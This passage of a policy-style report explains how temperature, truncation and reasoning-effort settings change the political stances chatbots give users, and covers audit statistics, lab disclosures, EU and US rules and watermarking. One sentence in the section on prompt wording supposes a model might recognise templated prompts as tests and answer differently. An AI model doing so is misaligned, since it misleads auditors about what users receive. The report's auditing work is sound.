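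temperature in the model = requested temperature × 0.3, for requests from 0 to 1

temperature in the model = requested temperature − 0.7, for requests above 1 and up to 2

A requested temperature of 1.0 becomes 0.3, and a developer who wants the model's own probabilities has to request 1.7. The next table applies the odds rule to a question on which the model's probabilities are split 60/40.

| Requested temperature | Temperature in the model | Split the developer would expect | Split after conversion |
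|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 69/31 | 94/6 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 64/36 | 87/13 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 60/40 | 79/21 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 56/44 | 60/40 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 55/45 | 58/42 |

A developer who keeps the default settings loses about half of the minority answers. A researcher who used this API and reported results "at temperature 1" would have measured the model at temperature 0.3.

DeepSeek published the formula and gave a quality reason for it, that 0.3 suits the model best. But the conversion happens inside DeepSeek's own service, so it isn't included with the weights. Atlas Cloud, another company that hosts the same model, lists a default temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1 on its *DeepSeek V3 0324* page. Unless Atlas Cloud also converts the value, a deployer who sent both companies the same request, with no temperature set, would get the minority answer to a 90/10 question about once in 24 answers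 from Atlas Cloud and about once in 1,500 from DeepSeek.

Inference.net prints DeepSeek's explanation below the instructions for Inference.net's own API. A developer can't easily tell whether "API" in the explanation means DeepSeek's service or Inference.net's. On the model's Hugging Face page, where DeepSeek distributes the weights, one user opened a discussion titled "What are the original sampling parameters?"

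### Hosts and deployers in between

Resellers can also change settings. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through a single interface. Anthropic rejects requests that set a custom temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenRouter (2026) documents that it drops the setting without notice and lets the request succeed. This keeps old programs running, which is presumably what most customers want, but a developer who relied on temperature 0 gets no signal that the setting no longer applies.

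Deployers' own software can also set a value without anybody intending it. Drupal, software for running websites, has a module that connects sites to language models. lbesenyei reported in *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`* that a test prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered an error about those two settings, although the tester had specified neither. The module had apparently filled in its own values. The code editor Cursor had a similar fault. After a customer complained that Opus 4.7 did not work through Amazon's hosting service, Cursor's staff confirmed in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* that their software was still sending a temperature.

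In both cases, people discovered the setting only because a lab had begun to reject it. With a model that accepted the value, the software would have kept using it, and neither the website's owner nor the programmer using Cursor would have had a reason to look for it.

### What users can see

People who use a chatbot directly have little information about its settings. According to Claude Skills Guide's *Claude Temperature Settings (2026)* (2026), neither Anthropic's chat website nor its programming tool Claude Code has a temperature control. DeepSeek's card gives a figure for the company's consumer website and app, but it is a technical document for people who want to run the model, and few app users are likely to read it. Regulators should decide whether companies must publish such figures.

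Some enthusiasts have had more control. According to the Gemini complaint, a large community writes interactive fiction with programs such as SillyTavern, which connect to a laboratory's API and let users adjust the temperature. When Google began ignoring the temperature they set, these users lost a control they had been using.

An ordinary user who repeats a question can learn something about the mix of answers, but can't tell whether training, the system prompt or a decoding setting produced that mix.

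### Reasoning effort as the new control

Laboratories have replaced the temperature setting with one for how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic calls it effort, with levels from low to max, and Google calls it the thinking level. More effort costs more and takes longer, and companies recommend it for difficult work such as programming and mathematics.

Like temperature, effort has a default that most requests inherit. On Anthropic's API, the default for Claude Opus 5 is high. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a lower default, medium, for the new model, which doesn't allow developers to switch reasoning off. At the same effort level, Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 did, and Anthropic advises developers to test the levels again rather than carry over an old choice. Anthropic raised the default in Claude Code to "xhigh", the second-highest level, when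 it launched Opus 4.7. Google sets Gemini 3.8 Flash to medium and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to minimal.

Intermediaries can also drop the effort setting. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its own effort option on Claude 4.6 and newer models. LiteLLM is software that passes requests on to many providers. Its *Day 0 Support* page shows it converting all five effort levels for Opus 4.7 into the same instruction to use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason.

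No formula like the odds rule predicts how reasoning effort changes a stance. A model that reasons longer may consider an argument it would otherwise have missed, or find more reasons for its initial position. Sai Sourabh Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (May 2026) measured the combined effect. Madur wrote 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current disputes such as predictive policing. Five models judged each scenario three times with reasoning and three times with little or none. Madur then compared the majority verdicts and the ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism, that the models named as their basis.

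| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Switching reasoning on left at least 91 per cent of each model's verdicts unchanged. Some of the changes may be noise, because when a model judged each scenario three times under the same conditions, its verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The amount of reasoning also differed between models by a factor of 80, so the table can't show which model is most sensitive to reasoning. Claude's verdicts may have been stable because 33 tokens of reasoning, roughly a sentence or two, left little room to change them.

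The models disagreed on 21 scenarios when they answered without reasoning. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. If the effect is real, reasoning makes different companies' models more alike, which would make a range of models less likely to supply a range of views. But the evidence is thin, because the result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. Scenarios picked for disagreement also tend to show less of it when measured again, even if nothing else changes. The same kind of selection effect could explain why the models were no longer unanimous on four scenarios once they reasoned.

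Reasoning may more clearly help models treat different people consistently. Ten of the base scenarios came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's race, religion or occupation. DeepSeek's verdict depended on that detail in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. No model got worse, but each improvement is a difference of only one or two scenarios.

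Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature 0 and the other two models at their providers' defaults, because Anthropic's reasoning mode did not allow 0. Comparing each model with itself still shows its most common verdict, but reveals little about how often it gives each verdict.

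## How to test the stances that users actually receive

An audit can describe a model correctly and still be wrong about a product built on it, because the two may use different temperatures. Suppose a model takes one side of a question in 70 per cent of its answers when sampled at temperature 1. An auditor who runs it at temperature 0 will see only that side, while a product running at temperature 1 gives the other side to 30 users in a hundred. An audit can also overstate how often users see the minority answer. DeepSeek ran its website and app at a temperature of 0.3 for V3-0324, which would turn a 70/30 split into 94/6. An auditor who tested the downloaded weights at temperature 1 would report about five times as many minority answers as the app's users see.

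A single greedy answer is especially uninformative because a model split 51/49 and a model split 99/1 both give their majority answer. Asking a hundred more times adds almost nothing. Twenty answers sampled at T = 1 easily distinguish the two models. The 99/1 model has an 82 per cent chance of taking the same side all 20 times, while the 51/49 model's chance is about one in 500,000.

### Matching the product

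The auditor should start from the settings the product uses, including temperature, truncation, system prompt and reasoning effort. The model's name is not enough to identify the version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT users got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while the coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. Results from testing one version may not apply to the other.

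Laboratories sometimes accept that a setting needs its own test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. OpenAI usually treats results for one as good evidence about the other, but it tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks. The card also says its results were measured offline unless otherwise stated, so they may not describe the live product.

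### How many answers to collect

Each repetition should be a new conversation, because a model may stick to earlier answers that are in its context. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sent every question as a separate request and recorded the exact model version that replied. They also used a temperature above 0, because repeated answers at temperature 0 are nearly identical and counting them as independent would overstate the sample size.

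For independent answers, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of answers)

At a true share of 70 per cent, 100 answers give 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 9 percentage points. An auditor who found exactly 70 per cent would report a range of 61 to 79. Rearranging the formula gives the number of answers for a chosen margin:

number of answers = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) ÷ margin²

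A margin of 5 points needs about 320 answers. Halving a margin always takes four times as many.

| True share | Margin with 20 answers | Margin with 100 answers | Answers needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 points | 9.8 points | 385 |
| 70% | 20 points | 9.0 points | 323 |
| 90% | 13 points | 5.9 points | 139 |

Comparing two products takes more answers than measuring one. If two products each give 100 answers and both have a true share near 70 per cent, a difference of up to about 13 points could be chance. The margin-of-error formula is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. If a stance never appears in 100 answers, its true share could still be as high as 3 per cent.

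Testers can use fewer samples by asking every question 20 times and then concentrating on the questions that drew divided answers. This will miss some divided questions, because one with a 90/10 split has a 12 per cent chance of producing 20 identical stances. The final estimate of each split should use only answers from the second round, because some questions will have looked evenly split in the first round by luck.

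### Varying the wording

Three hundred answers to one wording give a precise measurement for that wording, but users phrase their questions in many ways. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four small open models, using ten prompts and two values each of temperature, top-k and the number of beams in beam search. The decoding settings had no statistically significant effect on the scores, except for the number of beams in one model. The prompts strongly affected the economic scores, but not every model's social score. Because the scores combine the answers to all the propositions, temperature may still have changed individual answers. But the results show that an audit with only one prompt could be very inaccurate.

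An auditor can include the effect of wording in the margin by splitting the variance as Debevc and colleagues did:

variance of the estimate = variance between wordings ÷ number of wordings + average variance within a wording ÷ total number of answers

Suppose the true average share is 70 per cent, and the share for any one wording typically differs from that by 15 points. The table shows what 90 answers would give.

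| Design | Approximate margin |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 90 answers | 31 points |
| 6 wordings, 15 answers each | 15 points |
| 30 wordings, 3 answers each | 10 points |
| 90 wordings, 1 answer each | 9 points |

With six wordings, even 150 answers to each would only reduce the margin of error to 12 points. Many wordings with few repeats therefore give the most precise average, but some repeats are needed to distinguish the effect of wording from chance. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of models' stances on controversial issues, ran 15 trials of each of six neutral prompts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used five multiple-choice and two open-ended prompts about politicians' social media posts.

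Testing more wordings does not help if they are all unlike what people type. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared prompts made by inserting a topic into a fixed template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing real ones. Human judges found the model-written prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts less realistic. The templated and model-written prompts gave systematically different estimates of the same model's stance. The difference was clearest for prompts meant to represent a neutral user, because templates made the model appear to lean further toward the text in the slot.

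Models distinguished templated prompts from the others more sharply than people did. A model might therefore recognise a templated prompt as a test and answer differently, but Chalkidis did not check whether this happens.

### Turning text into stances

A person or program then has to label each answer's stance, and the labels should cover neutral answers and refusals. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) gave its labelling model a scale that separates answers wholly on one side from those that briefly mention the other, with further labels for balanced answers and refusals. Leaving out refusals can mislead. If 60 of 100 answers are refusals, 30 are in favour and 10 are against, then 75 per cent of the answers that take a side are in favour, but only 30 per cent of users receive an answer in favour. This matters for some real models, since *MillStone* found that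 Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side even when the prompt explicitly asked it to.

The classifier needs its own test against human labels. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of classifying models' written answers to poll questions. A program that searched for matching text was right 55 per cent of the time. A small language model was right 72 per cent of the time when given four worked examples, 96 per cent after training on 80 hand-labelled answers, and 99 per cent after training on 1,000.

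Classification errors can make a model's stances look more varied than they are. If a model always takes the same side and the classifier gets one answer in ten wrong, the audit will show a 90/10 split. At the same error rate, a true 70/30 split will appear as 66/34. Collecting more answers narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct this bias. The auditor should publish the classifier's accuracy along with each category's share and margin of error.

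### Why temperature 0 can give different answers

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 because of tiny numerical differences between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces these differences mainly to batching.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up the additions differently for different sizes. The token scores for one user's request can therefore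 change very slightly because other people are using the service, and this is enough to reverse the order of two almost tied tokens.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

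When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The new software was slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new software. The developers of the serving program SGLang built a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports between 1 and 18 different outputs per test in 50 trials of the normal mode, and exactly one in the new mode.

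Batching may explain why Libert and colleagues' insider-trading results varied as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures. But this variation cannot replace sampling, because it depends on the server's load and on which tokens happen to be nearly tied. A 992-to-8 split between two wordings therefore does not mean that the model gave the second a probability of 0.8 per cent. Fixing the batching problem makes a greedy audit repeatable, but the audit still cannot distinguish a model that favours one answer 51/49 from one that favours it 99/1.

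### Option probabilities and written answers

Reading a model's probabilities for the option letters can show a 70/30 split in one request, without sampling the hundreds of answers otherwise needed to estimate it. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that these probabilities may closely approximate how often each answer would appear over many identical requests, but warns that the first token may begin a preliminary comment instead of the answer.

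Wang and colleagues measured how often the two methods disagree. They gave six models 414 poll questions on public issues, each with the options in ten orders. For the first method, they recorded the option letter most likely to be the first token. For the second, they let the model write its answer and used their classifier to identify the choice. The methods disagreed in 66 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13 per cent for the largest.

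Refusals caused much of the disagreement. In its written answers, the smallest model refused about half the questions, but one of the option letters still had a higher probability than the others. A model may also open with "Sure" before choosing, and then the first-token probabilities describe a response that starts with a letter, which it would rarely write. The first-token method was also sensitive to the prompt. For the largest Llama 2 model, it picked C about 85 per cent of the time when the prompt included a worked example ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32 per cent when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

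Those models date from 2023, and a larger one usually follows the format better. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers held up better when the prompt changed, though the two methods were similarly robust in the one model whose first tokens matched its text. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, provide a later check on ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. They generated 32 million answers to political surveys using eight methods and changed the format by reversing the options or replacing letters with full text. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between formats and 0 means no more than chance, the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored as follows:

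| Method | Agreement between formats |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.27 |
| The same, with only valid options allowed | 0.53 |
| A generated choice, with only valid options allowed | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classifies | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues had the models imitate individual voters, so the scores don't directly measure how stable the models' own stances are. The scores are still a reason to compare option probabilities with written answers before relying on those probabilities, or on the probability-weighted scores of Debevc and colleagues and of Abels and colleagues. The auditor has to classify paragraphs if that is what users read.

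### What the laboratories disclose

Neither of the two best-known company tests of political bias states the temperature or top-p of the models it examined.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias, for five faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found that GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than its earlier models, including GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). The paper does not report the system prompt, the number of answers per prompt or a margin of error.

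An average score of 0.1 could mean that every answer is slightly biased or that one in ten is completely biased, which are very different experiences for users. The test also doesn't record how often the model takes each side.

OpenAI applied the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, which is the best way to make sure the tested settings match those in the product. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

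Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) discloses more, listing each model's reasoning mode and whether it had a system prompt. It used 1,350 pairs of requests for help with opposing positions and measured how often a model helped both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. However, the models were configured differently. Claude, for instance, had the system prompt from its consumer website and no extended reasoning, while GPT-5 had no system prompt and a low level of reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results, so the ranking partly reflects these differences in configuration.

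Temperature creates a smaller gap between test results and what users receive for GPT-5, which accepts only the default, than for Llama 4, which anyone can run at any value. Anthropic warns that results from a new run may fall somewhat outside the reported confidence intervals.

The grading also has a sharp cut-off. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description Anthropic published with the data, explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair, and the pair counted as even-handed if the grader's probability for "similarly helpful" passed 50 per cent. A model would therefore score 100 per cent even if that probability were only 55 per cent for every pair. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, the two graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs. But Anthropic ran into the same obstacle as outside auditors. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in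 Claude* says that GPT-5's token probabilities were not available, so the company could not perfectly match the two graders' thresholds.

Anthropic has continued this kind of testing. A 2026 system card from Anthropic includes a section on political bias and even-handedness.

### Two academic audits

Academic audits tend to state the temperature they use, but it isn't always the right one. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times per language, at a temperature of 0.5. They left the other sampling settings at each provider's default, so top-p may have differed between models.

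GPT-3.5 moved from −5.7 on the economic axis in English to −0.9 in French, while GPT-5.2 moved further left, from −5.7 to −7.4. Relative to English, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed in another language, although some of those models were almost tied. The audit handles uncertainty well, reporting how much the differences varied between runs and depended on particular questions. The most robust shifts were more than twice the run-to-run standard deviation. But the audit describes the models only at a temperature of 0.5. A user at a temperature of 1 would probably see more varied answers, and the average positions could differ too.

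Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 issues, including the status of Crimea and China's treatment of minorities. They set the temperature to 0.9 to capture a range of answers and asked each question in three wordings. They recorded the majority stance, marking it with an asterisk if any wording produced the opposite stance. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while most other models usually opposed it.

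With one answer per wording, the audit cannot show whether a reversal came from the wording or from chance. A missing asterisk is also weak evidence of a firm stance, because a model split 70/30 under every wording would still give three matching answers 37 per cent of the time. Estimating each share to within 5 points would have taken about 70,000 answers for the direct questions alone, compared with the 3,117 collected in the whole study.

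The temperature is also in doubt for two of the nine models, GPT-5 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models that reportedly accept only the default temperature. Both probably ran at 1, if the interface Alali and colleagues used allowed it, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

| Test | Temperature | Top-p | System prompt | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
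| Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Stated, differs between models | Not stated |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 0.5 | Provider's default | Stated | 4 in each language |
| Alali and colleagues | 0.9, doubtful for two models | Not stated | Not stated | 1 for each of three wordings |

### What outsiders can still measure

An outsider with enough access to a product can estimate which stances its users receive by asking it the same questions hundreds of times, classifying the answers and reporting the share of each. This doesn't require temperature controls or token probabilities. The outsider can also repeat the audit after an update, compare languages, and vary the reasoning effort where the product allows it. If an API fixes the temperature, testers can't set the wrong one, but the consumer product may still use a different system prompt, model version or sampler.

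The main drawback of sampling is that it takes many more requests. For 150 questions with one wording each, reading option probabilities takes 150 requests, while sampling to estimate each to within 5 percentage points takes up to about 58,000. Partial access to token probabilities doesn't always solve this. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's API returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so some options may be missing.

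Rare stances are particularly hard to find. An outsider needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a stance that appears in 0.1 per cent of answers. If the stance never appears, they cannot tell whether truncation removed it or the model gave it a very low probability.

An auditor also cannot tell from repeated questions why a product gives a particular mix of answers. An observed split of 69/31 could come from a model with that split at T = 1, from one with a 60/40 split run at T = 0.5, or from a system prompt. With open weights, the auditor can change one setting at a time to find the cause. With a closed model whose settings are fixed, the auditor can measure the split as precisely as the budget allows, but cannot work out how much of it is due to decoding or what users would read under another setting.

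## Disclosure and regulation of decoding settings

Outside auditors cannot work out a model's temperature and truncation settings from its answers, but the company that runs it could publish them in one line. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US rules on "unbiased" AI require this. Neither mentions temperature, truncation or sampling, though a regulator could stretch clauses in both to cover them.

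### The EU's documentation rules

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Two annexes list what the documents must contain, and neither mentions decoding settings. *Annex XI* (2024) covers the file that a provider keeps for regulators. It begins with six items: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its release date and distribution, "the architecture and number of parameters" (here, "parameters" means the weights), the format of its inputs and outputs, and its licence. The rest of the annex mainly covers design, training data, computation and energy. *Annex XII* lists what a provider must tell companies that build on its model.

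The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, turns both annexes into fields, none of which is for decoding settings. The form mentions inference, the running of a trained model, only in a field for the computation it takes and as an example of code that a provider might release. The closest field is for the "technical means (e.g. instructions for use, infrastructure, tools)" that a company needs to integrate the model, with a recommended length of 100 words. A provider could state its default temperature there, but that field is intended only for companies building on the model. Regulators must request the fields meant for them and keep the contents confidential.

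There is a good case for adding a field. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies that build on a model "need a good understanding of the models and their capabilities". A developer who requests a temperature of 1.0 and unknowingly gets 0.3, as could happen with DeepSeek's API, lacks that understanding. Adding the field would not need a new law, because the preamble to the EU AI Act envisages the Commission amending the annexes itself. The change would still miss many open-weight models, because the documentation commitment exempts free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

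The code covers system prompts, at least for the most advanced models, but leaves out decoding settings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reproduces Measure 7.1, which requires a provider's report on such a model to specify how the provider intends the model to operate, including by "providing the system prompt".

Article 13 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The article doesn't mention decoding, but a deployer can't properly interpret a hiring tool's rejection of a borderline applicant without knowing whether the tool samples its answers. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about compulsory voting, so the article wouldn't cover most of the answers relevant to this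 report.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses, as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Anyone relying on Article 13 will therefore need to check the timetable in the amended Act. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that would let more companies submit lighter technical documentation, which suggests it has little interest in requiring new documentation fields.

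### The US purchasing rules

The US rules address political bias directly, but only in models the federal government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

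The word "outputs" covers the effects of decoding, since a temperature setting that removes a minority view from a model's answers changes its outputs just as a system prompt does. But the word "intentionally" probably excludes nearly every real case, because engineers choose these settings for text quality. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgments through the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". A vendor could include its temperature setting under "other relevant documentation", but the order doesn't require it.

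The director of the Office of Management and Budget, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out how agencies should apply the order. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guides and a way to report biased answers. If an agency wants more, it can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results and methods of bias tests. The memo never names sampling settings. Three of its clauses come close:

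- A vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose "additional controls to modify an LLMs output". The examples are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters. The list is open-ended, so it could include a reseller that changes the temperature. It would not reach a laboratory that does the same to its own model.
- An agency can ask for the methodology of a vendor's bias tests. A proper answer would include the temperature, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stated in its published test.
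- An agency can ask about "modifications or configurations undertaken to comply with any regulation" of a foreign government. This could cover text watermarks that a company introduced because of EU law, and those do involve the sampler.

The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director extends it. Agencies are writing it into their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) cites it in a May letter on the subject.

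Lawfare notes that the neutrality standard is hard to enforce because a model's output is partly random and one prompt can produce a thousand different responses. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers to a question take a stance that an agency considers partisan. For every user who reports a violation, about nine others who ask the same question would see nothing wrong. A vendor worried about its contract could set T = 0.5, which would reduce that stance to about 1 per cent on a single-token answer. Complaints would nearly stop, although the model's probabilities would not change. The rules don't require this change, but they reward it because they invite complaints about single answers.

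### What the transparency index counts

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish an annual index of how transparent AI companies are. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. None of the indicators concerns temperature, truncation or any other sampling setting.

Some indicators cover related information. One covers whether a company discloses the default system prompt for at least one distribution channel. Another covers quantization in the version that customers receive. Quantization means storing a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Like temperature, it is a choice about how to serve a finished model, so such choices already count in the index. Other indicators cover the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat a company's evaluations.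 This code usually includes the temperature used in testing, which may differ from the product's.

A company can also get credit on the index for saying very little. One indicator covers whether a company discloses the characteristics it wants in its model's responses, such as an objective point of view. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gets the point for naming helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reader can't work out from those three words how often Claude takes each side of an argument. An indicator for decoding would need to require the actual values of the settings, because a sentence about "balanced sampling" would be just as uninformative.

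Voluntary disclosure is also declining. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100, and that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

### Watermarks and the sampler

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The usual method for text works through the sampler, so this transparency rule already affects decoding, although its purpose is unrelated to the stances a model expresses.

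The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a simple version in 2022. From a secret key and the preceding words, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. It then picks the word with the highest score:

score = r^(1/p)

Here p is the word's probability after temperature and truncation. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60 per cent and "grey" 40 per cent, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.7. Their scores are 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, and 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, so the software writes "grey". The r values change with the preceding words, and over many contexts the software chooses "overcast" 60 per cent of the time, matching its probability.

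Someone with the key can recompute r for every word in a text. The values average about 0.5 in text from another source and higher in watermarked text, because a high r made a word more likely to be chosen. The size of the difference depends on the temperature. The table assumes that every word is a choice between two candidates with an unmodified 60/40 split.

| Setting | Split after temperature | Average r of the chosen words | Words needed to stand out from chance |
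|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 55/45 | 0.67 | 28 |
| T = 1 | 60/40 | 0.66 | 29 |
| T = 0.3 | 79/21 | 0.61 | 59 |
| Greedy | 100/0 | 0.50 | No number is enough |

"Stand out" here means by three standard errors. Real texts need to be much longer, because most words in them are not close choices.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method based on the same principle. As evidence that it does no harm, Anthropic cites a test in which Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings measure quality and would not show a change in how often each stance appears, though in theory the method shouldn't cause one across varied texts.

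Anthropic introduced its watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act" and signed a code of practice on marking in July 2026, along with about 190 other signatories. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

On 3 November 2026, Anthropic noted that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 now carries the watermark, but that text from a request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k "might not carry it". The table shows why a low temperature would weaken the watermark, but not why a high one would, since flatter probabilities make a watermark easier to embed. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but a practical one is more likely, such as marking software that supports only the default settings on older models.

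The note means that deployers who change the mix of answers can also remove the mark. A European company that runs Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0.3 for consistency may therefore be publishing text without the mark that identifies it as Claude's. Anthropic tells deployers to assess for themselves what the marking rules require of their products.

A watermark also gives the public no information about a model's stances. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes Anthropic's policy as narrower than media coverage of it as a transparency milestone suggests. A detected watermark indicates that Claude probably wrote or processed a text, but it cannot show that Claude would have argued the opposite to four in ten readers.

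### The precedent of system prompts

Companies have more experience publishing system prompts than decoding settings. In August 2024 Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its website and mobile apps, and promised to log changes. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that experts broadly welcomed the move, and that one saw it as an attempt to present the company as the market leader in transparency. xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok after two unauthorised changes, one of which led to political censorship and the other to racially charged statements. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

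A system prompt is in plain language, so anyone can read an instruction to avoid criticising a politician and object to it. "Temperature 0.6" means nothing to most readers, and even an expert can't tell how it affects the answers to a question without knowing the model's probabilities. With both kinds of disclosure, readers have to trust that what is published is complete and accurate. The programmer Simon Willison found that Anthropic's published prompt left out the descriptions of the tools available to the model, and users have no direct way to check whether a published temperature is the one in use.

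### Five proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would reveal | Cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts (existing practice) | Instructions, in plain language | Very low | The published text may be incomplete |
| Publish the settings | Whether the provider sharpens or cuts the model's probabilities | Very low | A number alone says little |
| Publish stance distributions | What users receive | Tens of thousands of answers per test | Governments could press for views they favour |
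| Announce changes | When the mix of answers may have shifted | A new test for each update | False alarms, and silence about retraining |
| Give researchers access | Whether training or decoding produced the mix | Engineering, computing and vetting | It may help competitors copy the model |
| Let users choose | Variation, to those who look for it | Support, and some worse text | Most people keep the default |

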